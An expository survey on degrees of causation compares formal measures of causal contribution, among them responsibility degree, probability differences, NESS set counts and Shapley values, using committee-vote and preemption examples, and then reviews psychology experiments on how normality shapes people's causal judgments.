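Someone who thinks the person who dumped 900 pounds should pay more wants to know how much each person contributed to the porch's collapse. Degree of responsibility instead measures how far each act was from being pivotal. Philosophers and game theorists have proposed several measures of contribution, and a vote in a small committee shows how they differ. Member A has two votes, B and C have one each, and a motion needs three votes to pass. All three members vote for it. A's degree of responsibility is 1, because the motion would have failed if A had voted against it. B's vote would be pivotal only if C voted against the motion, and C's only if B did, so each has degree 1/2.

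Kaiserman's *Cause and Context* (2016) separates three meanings of "more of a cause". One is causing a larger part of an effect. If one company's breach of contract costs me £100 and another's costs me £400, the second company caused a larger part of my loss. Another is making a larger difference. If the First World War would have been shorter without Europe's rigid mobilisation schedules, but would not have happened at all without imperialism, then imperialism made the larger difference.

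Kaiserman illustrates the third meaning with another committee. The chair has two votes, three other members have one each, and a simple majority decides. All four vote against replacing some old equipment, which later injures an employee. The injury doesn't divide into parts, and no member could have prevented it by switching sides alone. Kaiserman still thinks the chair contributed more than the others. But all four members have the same degree of responsibility, 1/2, because each can be made pivotal by switching one other member's vote.

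### Comparing the result with and without the cause

Northcott (2008), in *Weighted Explanations in History*, measures a cause's strength by subtraction:

strength of C = E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W)

C₁ is the actual level of the cause, C₀ is a baseline for comparison, and W stands for the background conditions. E is the level of the effect, or its probability if the effect either happens or doesn't. W has to be the same in both terms. For example, we can't measure how much a kick accelerated a ball if there was a gust of wind only in the case without the kick.

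In our committee, A's vote has strength 1 − 0 = 1, and B's and C's votes have strength 1 − 1 = 0. In Kaiserman's committee, everyone's vote has strength 0. A vote with strength 0 can still be a cause, because Northcott starts from causes that everyone already accepts and asks only which is strongest. But a member who stayed at home would also score 0.

The scores are not shares of the result. Northcott assumes that neither the British nor the Prussians alone could have beaten Napoleon at Waterloo. Each army then has strength 1, even if one had ten times as many soldiers as the other. The same is true of the two people who overloaded the 999-pound porch.

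The baseline also affects the score. If A can split the two votes and we compare casting both with casting only one, A's strength drops from 1 to 0, because the motion would still have had three votes. Northcott accepts that the choice of baseline depends on what we want to know, but holds that the score is objective once we have chosen a baseline.

Historians often have to weigh causes that work only in combination. In an example with invented figures, Northcott supposes that mass unemployment, Hitler's charisma and widespread anti-Semitism together gave a Nazi government a probability of 0.8. Without unemployment the probability would have been 0.1, without Hitler's charisma 0.2, and without anti-Semitism 0.3. Each cause's strength is the amount by which the probability falls without it, so the strengths are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. These add up to 1.8, more than the joint probability of 0.8.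 Northcott sees nothing wrong with this, since several causes can each be responsible for most of an effect.

Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, classify this approach as measuring how close a cause was to being necessary, although Northcott rejects the older tradition of tying a cause's importance to its necessity. Other accounts measure how close a cause was to being sufficient. Baron and colleagues illustrate the difference with a forest fire that started when lightning hit a tree. Oxygen was closer to being necessary, because no fire could have started without it, whereas a careless smoker might have started one without the lightning. But the lightning was much closer to being sufficient, because forests always contain oxygen and seldom burn. Sartorio, in *Causation Doesn’t Come in Degrees*, uses a similar reversal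 in ranking to argue against degrees of causation altogether.

### Raising the probability of the effect

Sprenger (2017), in *Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength*, defends a similar subtraction for probabilities:

strength of C for E = p\*(E | C) − p\*(E | ¬C)

The asterisk means that these are the probabilities after an intervention on C. Ice cream sales and swimming pool visits both rise in hot weather, but forcing ice cream sales up would not increase pool visits, so the strength is 0.

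To apply this to the committee, suppose each member decides how to vote by tossing a fair coin. If A votes for the motion, it passes unless B and C both vote against it, so its probability of passing is 3/4. If A votes against the motion, it can't pass, so A's strength is 3/4. If B votes for the motion, it passes whenever A also votes for it, which has probability 1/2. If B votes against the motion, it passes only if A and C both vote for it, which has probability 1/4. B's strength is therefore 1/4, and so is C's.

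These figures would be the same if C had voted against the motion, because the calculation doesn't use the actual votes. If we hold the other members' votes fixed instead of tossing coins for them, we get Northcott's 1, 0 and 0.

Sprenger derives the formula from conditions that a measure of causal strength should meet. The basic condition is that strength depends only on the probability of the effect with the cause and its probability under some alternative. Strength must not fall when the first probability rises or rise when the second does. Many formulas meet this condition, including ratios, so Sprenger adds more conditions.

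Under one condition, called Separability of Effects, adding a separate outcome to the effect should raise a cause's strength if the cause makes that outcome more likely, and lower it if the cause makes that outcome less likely. Suppose that setting more homework raises the proportion of students who pass with honours from 10% to 15%, but lowers the proportion with an ordinary pass from 60% to 50%. The homework's strength for passing at all should then be lower than its strength for passing with honours. Sprenger proves that only a difference of probabilities meets both this condition and the basic one, if we treat measures that always rank causes in the same order as the same measure. With the difference, the strengths for the two kinds of pass add up, so the homework's strength for passing at all is 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05.

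This result doesn't determine which alternative to compare the cause with. Sprenger compares it with its absence, ¬C, rather than with the average over all cases, because the average depends on how many cases have the cause. In a trial with 100 treated patients and 50 controls, a measure based on the average could reach at most 1/3, but if the group sizes were swapped, it could reach 2/3.

Sprenger also supports the difference measure with a rule about causal chains. If C affects E only through an intermediate event X, the strength of C for E should be the strength of C for X multiplied by the strength of X for E. For example, if a drug raises the probability of a chemical change by 0.5, and the change raises the probability of recovery by 0.4, the drug's strength for recovery is 0.2. Sprenger argues for multiplication partly because it is the simplest rule under which a chain is never stronger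 than its weakest link. Together with the basic condition, and with ¬C as the alternative, this rule again allows only measures that rank causes in the same order as the difference measure.

A ratio of probabilities fails both tests, and it also stays the same when an unrelated event is added to the effect. Suppose a painkiller raises the chance of headache relief from 40% to 80%, while an unrelated fall in cholesterol has a 10% chance with or without it. The chance of both happening rises from 4% to 8%. The ratio is 2 in each case, so the painkiller would be just as strong a cause of both effects together as of the relief alone. The difference in probabilities falls from 40 percentage points to 4, which seems right.

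The proofs depend on their conditions, which someone with a different purpose could reject. Sprenger concedes this and shows that other plausible conditions lead to other measures. In his example, an assassin poisons a king's wine, and a reliable backup would have shot the king if he had not drunk it. The difference measure gives the poisoning a strength of about 0, because the king would have died anyway. The probability of death given the poison, p(E | C), is about 1 and is the better guide to whether the poison was enough to kill him.

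Sprenger's difference measure is well suited to general tendencies. In a clinical trial, doctors call this difference the absolute risk reduction. For Joe's insecticide, it is 10 percentage points for every neighbour, whether or not they caught a cold. Sprenger doesn't claim that it measures degrees of actual causation. He also leaves out how normal an event is, although normality affects people's causal judgments.

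### Coming close to being enough

Kaiserman measures a cause's contribution by p(E | C), the probability of the effect given the cause. In his view, causation itself has no degrees, but several events can cause an effect together and contribute to it unequally. He compares this to two people who join hands around a tree. Neither surrounds the tree "a lot", but the one with longer arms contributes more to surrounding it.

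Suppose that events C₁ to Cₙ together caused E, which requires that they guaranteed E jointly and that no smaller group of them did. The contribution of Cᵢ is then:

P(E | Cᵢ) / [P(E | C₁) + … + P(E | Cₙ)]

The formula compares how close each event came to guaranteeing the effect on its own. Dividing by the total turns the results into shares that add up to 1.

In our committee, A's and B's votes together were just enough to pass the motion, and so were A's and C's. Kaiserman treats these as two separate causings of the same result. If each member votes by a fair coin flip, the motion passes with probability 3/4 given that A votes for it and 1/2 given that B does. A's share of the first causing is therefore (3/4)/(3/4 + 1/2) = 3/5, and B's is 2/5. In the second, A again has 3/5 and C has 2/5. The formula doesn't combine a member's shares of different causings into one number.

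In Kaiserman's own committee example, the chair and any one other member are enough for a majority, and so are the three other members without the chair. In each of the three causings that include the chair, the chair has a share of about 0.58 and the other member has 0.42. In the remaining causing, the three members have 1/3 each. The result therefore matches the judgment that the chair contributed more than the other member in the same causing.

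However, the shares also depend on how likely people were to vote as they did. Suppose that A votes for nine motions out of ten, while B and C still toss coins. The motion now passes with probability 9/10 given B's vote for it, but still 3/4 given A's. B's share rises to about 55% and A's falls to about 45%, although A cast twice as many votes. B's vote came closer to being enough only because A was likely to vote the same way, which is hard to accept as a reason to say that B contributed more.

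The shares also depend on which conditions we take for granted. If a drunk driver crashes in a rainstorm, the drunkenness has a larger share when we count only the drunkenness and the rain than when we also count the tyres and the slope of the road. Kaiserman accepts this dependence on context and argues that courts should use such shares to divide liability.

### Counting the groups that were enough

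The idea of a group that was just enough comes from the NESS test, which H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré first stated and Richard Wright developed. An event is a cause if it belongs to a set of events that all occurred and were together sufficient for the outcome, but would not have been sufficient without it. B's vote counts as a cause because A's and B's votes were enough together and A's alone was not. We can therefore apply the test to cases of overdetermination without imagining that anyone voted differently.

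Preemption is harder to handle. Halpern discusses one of Wright's examples, in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. The poisoning and the drinking together seem sufficient for her death, but the drinking alone is not, so the poisoning appears to be a cause. Wright replies that the set must also include Pamela's being alive when the poison took effect, which she was not. Halpern objects that this condition adds nothing to the set's sufficiency, because anyone who drinks the poisoned tea will die, either from the poison or from something quicker. The test therefore needs a definition of "sufficient" that accounts for how the death came about.

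Structural equations are one way to define actual causation. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) points out that Pearl originally set out to express the NESS idea in causal models, and complains that the many later definitions, including Halpern and Pearl's, ignored that aim.

Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees use the test to measure how much an event contributed. They agree that an event either is or is not a necessary part of a particular sufficient set, but it can be a necessary part of several such sets, so they count them. Dividing each event's count by the total for all the events gives shares that add up to 1.

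The result depends on which sets we count. Legal theorists usually require a minimal sufficient set, in which every member is necessary. Our committee has two such sets, {A, B} and {A, C}. A belongs to both, and B and C belong to one each, so the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Braham and van Hees instead count every sufficient set in which the event being measured is necessary, or "critical", even if other members are not. This adds {A, B, C}, where A is critical but B and C are not. A is then critical in three sets, and B and C in one each, so the shares are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

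They give a good reason for counting critical sets rather than minimal sets. Suppose all five members of a committee vote for a proposal, which passes if either the first member or at least three of the other four vote for it. The first member could have passed it alone, but belongs to only one minimal set, while each of the others belongs to three. Counting minimal sets would therefore give the first member 1/13 and each of the others 3/13. Counting critical sets gives the first member 11/23 and each of the others 3/23.

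We also have to decide what a single act is before counting. Braham and van Hees split an agent's conduct into separate acts where they can, and divide amounts of the same substance into equal units. If A cast two separate ballots, there are four equal votes, and any three are enough. Each vote gets 1/4, so A's share is 1/2 instead of 3/5.

Splitting acts this way also removes the strange result that the largest polluter's share fell after it took over a smaller firm. If we count each of the 16 units of toxin as a separate act, the takeover raises the polluter's share from 6/16 to 7/16.

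Likewise, if we count 100-pound sacks, the person who dumped 900 pounds on the porch gets a share of 9/10, whether the porch could bear 99 pounds or 999. This is the answer wanted by people who think the size of the load matters. But we don't need to count sets to get it. Equal units always get equal shares, so each person's share is just their fraction of the total weight.

### Averaging over the order of joining

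Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953. If the members of a group join one at a time, each adds some amount to the result on arrival. A member's Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible joining orders.

Three committee members can join in six orders. In the order A, B, C, the motion reaches three votes when B joins, so B gets the credit. In the order A, C, B, C gets it. In the other four orders, A joins second or third and brings the total to three or four, so A gets the credit. A's share is therefore 4/6 = 2/3, and B and C have 1/6 each.

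With n members, and v(S) for the result when only the members of S contribute, the value for member i is:

Σ (|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n! × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

The sum runs over every set S that contains i, and |S| is the number of members in S. In a vote, the term in square brackets is 1 if i is critical in S and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value therefore uses the same critical sets as Braham and van Hees, but weights them by size. In our committee, each two-member set has weight 1/6 and the full committee has weight 1/3. A gets 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 2/3, while B and C get 1/6 each.

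| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Northcott's formula, actual votes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability raising, fair-coin votes | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Share of a causing, fair-coin votes | 3/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| Count of minimal sets | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Count of critical sets | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Three of these rows come from the same facts. A would be critical in three of the four ways that B and C can vote. B would be critical in one of the four ways that A and C can vote, and C in one of the four ways that A and B can vote. Probability raising divides these counts by 4, and Braham and van Hees divide them by their total, 5. The Shapley value weights the sets before adding them up. These measures therefore differ mostly in how they average, and the facts of the vote give no reason to prefer one.

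In the elections between Mr. B and Mr. G, we can hold the losing side's votes fixed and divide the victory among the winner's supporters. They are all in the same position, so each gets an equal share: 1/11 at 11–0, 1/6 at 6–5, 1 at 1–0 and 1/100 at 100–99. Dividing each degree of responsibility by the total gives the same shares, so these also match the intuition behind the 100–99 voter's protest. Each supporter still gets less in the 11–0 landslide than at 6–5.

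The drawback of the Shapley value is that it doesn't show what a voter could have changed. Each supporter has a share of 1/100 both in a 100–99 victory, where every supporter was pivotal, and in a 100–0 victory, where no single vote mattered. The two ways of calculating shares differ when voters have unequal power. In our committee, A's share is only 1/2 if we divide the degrees of responsibility by their total, but 2/3 if we use the Shapley value.

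The Shapley value can also turn Northcott's strengths into shares. Critics worried that if we remove causes one after another, their strengths depend on the order of removal. Once we have removed mass unemployment, for example, removing anti-Semitism makes little further difference. Northcott answers that a cause has different strengths against different backgrounds. The Shapley value instead averages each cause's contribution over all the orders. Northcott supposes that each of the three factors alone would have given a Nazi government a probability of 0.05. If we also assume that the probability would have been 0 without any of them, the Shapley values are about 0.32 for unemployment, 0.27 for Hitler's charisma and 0.22 for anti-Semitism. The ranking is the same as before, but the values now add up to 0.8, the probability with all three factors.

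Braham and van Hees rejected the Shapley value. Shapley derived it partly from the axiom of additivity, which says that a player's value in a combination of two games is the sum of their values in each. Braham and van Hees argue that combining two situations produces a new causal structure, and that there is no reason to expect contributions in it to be sums of the old ones. This is a fair objection to the derivation, but someone can find the average over orders reasonable without accepting the axiom. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025) define counterfactual Shapley values within causal models as one of three quantities that describe an event's causal history.

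### Varying the details and transferring energy

All of these measures compare an event with its absence or with some other baseline. The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 2000 that we also consider small changes to the event. On this account, C influences E if a substantial range of slightly different versions of C would have changed whether, when or how E happened. C is a cause of E if it influences E directly or through a chain of influences.

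Lewis's idea of influence works well for Suzy and Billy. If Suzy had thrown slightly earlier or with a heavier rock, the bottle would have broken slightly earlier or into different pieces. Similar changes to Billy's throw would have made no difference as long as his rock still arrived second. He said that influence has degrees "in a rough and multi-dimensional way", but he gave no rule for counting the changes. We can say that A's vote in the committee had more influence on whether the motion passed, but not how much more.

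Michael Strevens devised a counterexample in which Sylvie and Bruno fire identical balls at a jar. Bruno aims straight at it, while Sylvie's ball is set to ricochet twice on the way there. The balls collide in mid-air and swap paths, so Sylvie's ball breaks the jar and Bruno's ricochets away. If Sylvie had fired a millisecond earlier or aimed slightly to one side, the balls would have missed each other, and Bruno's would have broken the jar in just the same way. Her shot therefore seems to have no direct influence on the breaking, even though her ball broke the jar.

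Sungho Choi replied that a chain of influence connects Sylvie's shot to the jar's breaking. A change in the mass or shape of her ball just before the collision would have altered the collision and so the way the jar broke. Her shot influenced the state of the ball at that moment, so the shot counts as a cause after all.

Joshua Goh accepts this reply for the sake of argument, but argues that Lewis's account still gets the degrees wrong. Changes in timing, direction, mass and shape all give Bruno's shot influence over the breaking, while only changes in mass and shape carry through the weaker link in Sylvie's chain. On Lewis's account, Bruno's shot is therefore more of a cause than Sylvie's, but Goh thinks hers was at least as much of a cause.

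The argument assumes that a cause's influence through a chain is no greater than the influence at the chain's weaker link, and Goh supports this with further cases. In one, a recruit signals a gunman to shoot a prisoner, whom a colonel would otherwise have shot at the same moment. Giving the gunman a choice of rifles would increase his influence on how the prisoner dies, but it would not seem to make the recruit's signal more of a cause. The assumption is plausible, but comparing four kinds of change with two gives only a rough count. Goh's case shows most clearly that Lewis's account needs a rule for counting changes before we can trust the degrees it assigns.

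Other philosophers look at the process that connects cause and effect. Michael Moore holds that causation is a scalar relation, meaning it comes in amounts. He thinks causal strength is diluted as it passes along a chain, so an early cause usually contributes less than a late one unless it was very strong to begin with (Demirtas 2022, *Causation comes in degrees*). Northcott disagrees, because an early link can make as much difference as a later one.

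Demirtas suggests that if causes transfer energy or another conserved quantity, as some theories hold, the amount transferred could measure how much each cause contributed. If three people carry a marble table, with one very strong person holding one end and the other two sharing the opposite end, the strong person transfers more energy and so contributes more. This gives a clear answer for tables and rocks but not for votes, because a member who raised a hand more vigorously would not have contributed more to passing the motion.

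### What each measure does with Suzy and Billy

The measures differ even more over preemption. The table covers the case where both children throw and Suzy's rock arrives first. For the measures that need probabilities, we assume that each child throws with probability 1/2 and never misses.

| Measure | Input | Shares? | Suzy and Billy | Single case or tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | equations and actual values | no | 1 or 1/2, and 0 | single case |
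| Northcott's formula | result with and without the cause | no | 0 and 0 | single case |
| Probability raising | probabilities after interventions | no | 1/2 and 1/2 | tendency |
| Share of a causing | a list of causes, and chances | yes, within a causing | 1 and no value | single case, using general chances |
| Count of critical sets | acts performed, and which sets are enough | yes | 1/2 and 1/2 | single case |
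| Shapley value | result for every group | yes | 1/2 and 1/2 | single case or tendency, depending on the results used |
| Lewis's influence | effects of small changes | no | more for Suzy | single case |
| Energy transferred | physical process | can be | all for Suzy | single case |

Kaiserman's formula applies only to causes, so it gives Billy no value once another theory has established that his throw was not a cause. Probability raising, the count of critical sets and the Shapley value give the children equal values because their inputs, like the simple model of the story, record only that either throw would have been enough.

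We can correct the count and the Shapley value by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit, as in the modified definition of causation. Suzy's throw is then the only one that can break the bottle, so both measures give her 1 and Billy 0. Northcott's formula would also give her 1 if W could include this fact, but he limits W to conditions that hold when the cause occurs, and Billy's rock fails to hit only after Suzy has thrown.

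## Why do unusual events seem to be more of a cause?

Suppose a player wins a prize by rolling a six on a die and getting heads on a coin. The prize requires both, so each is pivotal and has degree of responsibility 1. But according to *Degrees of Token Causality* (Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg, 2026), people tend to call the six more of a cause than the heads. Degree of responsibility can't explain this preference, because it doesn't depend on how likely an event was. Psychologists use the term "causal selection" for singling out some of an outcome's causes.

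Illari and colleagues credit the example to *Causal superseding* (Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues, 2015), but the original experiment was slightly different. Alex flips a coin and rolls two dice, and wins with heads and a high enough total. Some participants read that the total had to be above 2, which is almost certain, and others that it had to be above 11, which has a 1 in 36 chance. Alex gets heads and a 12. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Alex won because of the coin flip. The average was 5.19 with the easy roll and 2.88 with the hard one, although Alex needed heads in both cases. People therefore saw the coin flip as less of a cause when the roll needed to win was unlikely. Participants didn't rate the dice, so the experiment doesn't show that people see the dice roll as more of a cause than the coin flip.

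When heads or the dice alone would have won, the coin flip's average rating did not differ significantly between the easy roll (4.27) and the hard one (4.46). This counts against the idea that there is a fixed amount of causality and the unlikely roll takes some of it from the coin. Kominsky and colleagues propose that people readily imagine a more usual roll in place of an unusual one. With the more usual roll, heads would not have won if Alex needed both, but would still have won if either was enough.

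Breaking a rule has the same effect on causal judgments as being unlikely. In another of their experiments, Suzy and Billy enter an office together and set off a motion detector that responds to two people. Participants rated Suzy as a cause at 4.11 on average when Billy was supposed to be there and 2.46 when he was not supposed to be. Many researchers therefore treat both unlikely and forbidden events as departures from what is normal.

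### Ranking causes by their most normal alternative

Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock added normality to the definition of actual causation in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013). They start from the updated Halpern-Pearl definition and call a possible world a "witness" for a cause if it shows that the outcome depends on that cause. They order worlds by how normal they are and rank each cause by its most normal witness.

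In a standard example, administrative assistants may take a receptionist's pens, but professors may not. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Each act is pivotal. The witness for the professor's act is a world where only the assistant takes a pen, which is allowed, while the witness for the assistant's act is a world where only the professor takes one, which breaks the rule. The first world is more normal, so the professor's act ranks higher as a cause, and most people say that the professor caused the problem.

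The same reasoning applies to the die landing on six and the coin landing heads. The witness for the six is a world where the coin still lands heads but the die shows another number. The witness for the heads is a world where the die still shows a six but the coin lands tails. Since a die usually doesn't show a six, the witness for the six is more normal, so the six is more of a cause than the heads.

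This method ranks causes without giving them numbers. It ranks the six above the heads, but it would give the same order if the prize needed a one-in-a-million draw instead of a six. The order can also be incomplete. Suppose an alarm goes off only because Billy enters a room against the rules during a rare power surge. The witness for Billy's entry still contains the rare surge, and the witness for the surge still contains the broken rule. Unless the modeller decides which of these is less normal, neither cause ranks above the other. Halpern and Hitchcock describe degree of responsibility as "quite different in spirit" from their own notion. Degree of responsibility depends on the number of changes, while their notion depends on how normal the result would be, so the two can be used together.

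The ordering doesn't match people's judgements when either event would have been enough. If the player wins with a six or heads and gets both, the witness for each is the same world, with neither a six nor heads, so the two tie as causes however rare sixes are. But people tend to favour the more common cause in such cases.

### Imagining the event away, or imagining it again

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, proposed a measure that reverses the ranking in this way. To judge how strongly C caused E, a person imagines many alternatives. The more normal C is, the more often it happens in them.

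- If C doesn't happen, the person keeps everything else as it was and checks whether E disappears. This tests whether C was necessary.
- If C does happen, the person lets the other events vary and checks whether E occurs. This tests whether C was sufficient.

The causal strength of C is the proportion of alternatives that pass:

κ(C, E) = P(not C) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency

Suppose the only other cause of E is A. If E needs both C and A, C's necessity is 1 and its sufficiency is P(A), so κ = 1 − P(C) + P(C)P(A). If either one is enough for E and both happened, C's necessity is 0 and its sufficiency is 1, so κ = P(C).

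If winning the prize requires both a six and heads, the six scores 1 − 1/6 + 1/12 = 11/12 and heads scores 1 − 1/2 + 1/12 = 7/12. If either is enough, the six scores 1/6 and heads scores 1/2. A rare event's score depends mostly on whether the event was necessary for the outcome, and the six was necessary only in the first game.

Icard and colleagues let P stand for how readily people imagine an event, so it doesn't have to be a real frequency. How readily people imagine an event depends on rules as well as likelihood, and Icard and colleagues leave open how people combine the two.

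Sprenger's difference in probabilities ranks the six and the heads in the same way. It gives the six 1/2 and the heads 1/6 when the prize needs both, and 1/2 and 5/6 when either is enough. But an event's strength on this measure doesn't depend on its own probability. If the prize needs both, the strength of the heads is the chance of a six, even if the coin nearly always lands heads. The measure therefore can't explain why an event's rating changes when only that event becomes less normal.

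Icard and colleagues tested for this change. They recruited 480 people for each of two experiments and gave each person one short story, in which an outcome needed either both of two causes or just one of them. The first experiment varied whether Billy broke a rule, and the second varied how likely one of the causes was. After excluding people who misread the story, they had 426 participants in the first experiment and 370 in the second. The table shows average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, that the outcome was caused by Billy in the first experiment, or by the event whose likelihood varied in the second.

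| What varied | Outcome needed both: normal, abnormal | Either was enough: normal, abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Billy broke a rule | 3.37, 5.61 | 4.18, 3.25 |
| How likely the event was | 4.58, 5.58 | 4.67, 3.89 |

The effect reversed in both experiments, as the measure predicted, though it was smaller when either cause was enough. This is hard to explain as a side effect of blame. If people rated Billy as more of a cause because they wanted to blame him, breaking a rule should not have lowered his rating. Kominsky and colleagues also found that Billy's rule-breaking lowered Suzy's rating even when the outcome was good (emails containing viruses were deleted). Blame may still play some part. In the first experiment by Icard and colleagues, breaking a rule raised Billy's rating least in the one story with a good outcome, perhaps because people were reluctant to give a wrongdoer credit.

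These experiments compared only a normal and an abnormal version of each story. In 2019 Adam Morris and colleagues varied the probabilities of both events more finely. Quillien and Lucas (2023) reanalysed this work in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*. When the outcome needed both events, an event got higher ratings if it was unlikely and the other was likely. When either event was enough, an event got higher ratings if it was likely and the other was unlikely. The effect of the other event's probability in this second case contradicts κ = P(C), under which that probability makes no difference.

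### Staying close to what happened

Quillien and Lucas give a different account of how people imagine alternatives and what they do with them. On their view, people imagine alternatives that are likely but also close to what actually happened. For each event that doesn't depend on others in the model, the imagined value is a copy of the actual one with probability s. Otherwise it is a fresh draw from the usual probabilities. The chance of imagining X = x is therefore:

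s × δ(x) + (1 − s) × Pr(x)

Here δ(x) is 1 if X = x actually happened and 0 if it didn't. The value of s that best fitted their experiments was 0.73. A person who has just seen a six would then imagine another six with probability 0.73 + 0.27/6 = 0.775, and a person who has just seen heads would imagine heads again with probability 0.73 + 0.27/2 = 0.865.

The person then judges how strongly the cause C and the effect E go together across these alternatives. In simple cases, where nothing influences both C and E, the strength is their correlation. Suppose the person imagines C with probability p and A with probability q. The correlation between C and E is √[q(1 − p)/(1 − pq)] if E needs both C and A, and √[p(1 − q)/(p + q − pq)] if either is enough. The second formula rises with p and falls with q, which is the pattern Morris and colleagues found.

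The table compares the accounts on the two versions of the game, when the player gets both a six and heads.

| Account | Prize needs both: six, heads | Either is enough: six, heads |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Graded causation | six ranks higher | tie |
| Difference in probabilities | 1/2, 1/6 | 1/2, 5/6 |
| Icard and colleagues | 11/12, 7/12 | 1/6, 1/2 |
| Quillien and Lucas, s = 0.73 | 0.77, 0.56 | 0.33, 0.45 |

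The last three accounts rank the causes alike in both games, so Quillien and Lucas used more complicated games to distinguish their account from Icard and colleagues' measure. In one, a player draws a ball from each of four urns and wins with at least three coloured balls. Two urns contain one coloured ball in ten, and the other two contain nine in ten. The player draws four coloured balls, so no single draw was necessary for the win. The likely draws then score higher on Icard and colleagues' measure, while the unlikely draws score higher on Quillien and Lucas's correlation. The 37 participants rated the unlikely draws 6.45 on average and the likely ones 5.35, on a scale from 1 to 9.

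In another game, a player draws from three urns of 20 balls, which hold 1, 10 and 19 coloured balls, and needs two coloured balls to win. When the player drew three coloured balls, participants rated the one from the middle urn highest as a cause of the win, at 6.52, compared with 5.52 for the rarest and 5.12 for the most common. When the ball from the urn with 19 coloured balls was black, they rated the rarest draw highest, at 7.65, compared with 6.36 for the middle one. The rules and probabilities were the same in both cases, so people must have considered what actually happened. Across these five average ratings, the correlation with predictions was 0.99 for the newer account and 0.67 for the older one.

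The older measure did slightly better in the next experiment. Players won if they drew an orange ball from an urn that was 95% orange and at least one purple ball from two other urns, which were 90% and 5% purple. Both measures correctly predicted which draw people would rate highest. But the older measure's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.98, compared with 0.80 for the newer one, because it also predicted how ratings compared between outcomes of the game. The two measures fit individual ratings almost equally well.

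*What Explains Causal Selection?* (Woodward, 2026) proposes a simpler explanation for the three-urn results. On this account, people first pick the most likely combination of draws that would have won, then choose the less likely draw within it. If all three draws succeed, the most likely winning pair comes from the two urns with the highest chances of success, so people choose the draw from the middle urn. If the draw from the highest-chance urn fails, only the other two remain, so people choose the one with the lowest chance. This rule also fits the results of the four-urn game, but not those for the orange and purple balls. The most likely winning pair there is an orange ball and a purple ball from the 90% urn. The purple ball is the less likely of the two, so the rule predicts that people will favor it, but when all three draws succeeded, they rated the orange ball higher (7.44 against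 6.17).

The newer account also has difficulties. In the game with Alex, when either heads or the dice were enough, its formula gives the coin flip a strength of about 0.08 with the easy roll and 0.49 with the hard one. Kominsky and colleagues found almost no difference between the two, as the older measure predicts. Their null result came from only about fifty people, but a difference as large as the formula predicts should have been visible.

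Neither account explains the result of an experiment by Tobias Gerstenberg and Thomas Icard that Woodward discusses. In an animation, a ball goes through a gate only if two other balls both hit it, but a separate barrier blocks each of those two balls. Either barrier alone is enough to keep the ball out, so the older measure and the correlation both favour the barrier that usually blocks its ball. But people chose each barrier about half the time.

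*Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) tested a model called the Exogenous Sampler on a more realistic situation, with uncertain causal links and both near and distant causes. The Exogenous Sampler did as well as the leading models and also specified the mental steps behind a judgment, though every model failed in some cases. The reversal between the two kinds of game is well supported, but it is still unclear how people arrive at it.

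### Do norms decide what is a cause?

These findings raise the question of whether norms are part of what people mean by "cause", or only affect which causes they choose to mention. David Lewis took the second view. He set aside the "principles of invidious discrimination" by which people single out some causes over others, and tried to analyse a sense of "cause" that applies equally to all of an event's causes.

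In a common example, a gardener named Jack fails to water some plants, and they die. The Queen didn't water them either, and they would have lived if she had. People say that Jack's failure killed the plants and that the Queen's did not. Woodward discusses a worry that Bebb and Beebee raised in 2024, that if both judgments are true, causation seems to depend partly on who was supposed to do what, and not only on how the world works.

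A normality ordering can express either view. If we use it only to rank causes, the Queen's omission is a cause with a low rank, because a world where she waters Jack's plants is unusual. If we also use it to rule out witnesses less normal than the actual world, as in Halpern's replacement for the list of allowable settings, the Queen's omission isn't a cause at all. But then the assistant's taking a pen isn't a cause either if assistants normally take them, which is hard to accept, since the receptionist would have had a pen if the assistant hadn't taken one.

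Woodward argues that people make several kinds of causal judgment, which answer different questions, and that norms affect only some of them. When Suzy's rock reaches the bottle before Billy's, it doesn't seem to matter which of them throws rocks more often. He cites forthcoming experiments by Patricia Cheng and colleagues with simulated collisions, in which people gave the event that produced the effect the highest possible rating and the preempted backup zero, regardless of how common each was. Similarly, whether a poison killed someone doesn't depend on how often people swallow it.

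Some ratings are hard to reconcile with this view. In the deleted emails experiment, the emails were deleted only if both Billy and Suzy logged in. When Billy logged in without being allowed to, Suzy's average rating was only 2.13 out of 7, so most people seem to have denied that she caused the deletion. If people distinguish being a cause from being the main cause, they should have agreed that she was a cause. They may instead have taken "Suzy caused it" to mean that she was the main cause. Woodward expects people would accept the less favoured factor as a cause if asked directly, but knows of no published experiment that has tested this.

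Others think that ordinary causal claims are partly claims about responsibility. *Following the FAD* presents evidence that Halpern and Hitchcock's account, among others, doesn't match people's judgments about variations on a simple story, and uses the responsibility view to repair their account. The responsibility view is more plausible for professors and gardeners than for dice and coins, because people don't hold dice and coins responsible.

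A preference for unusual causes can also be useful even if it doesn't track which cause did more. Someone who wants to win the prize again should try to control the die, since the coin will land heads half the time anyway. If either of two diseases is enough to kill, preventing the more common one will save more lives. Woodward points out that these choices match people's causal selections in both kinds of case. They don't always match, because a rare cause is not always easy to control. We can't produce lightning as easily as we can light a match, for example, even though lightning is rare. On this explanation, people prefer the six because controlling the die would help more in future games, even though the six did no more than the heads to win this one.

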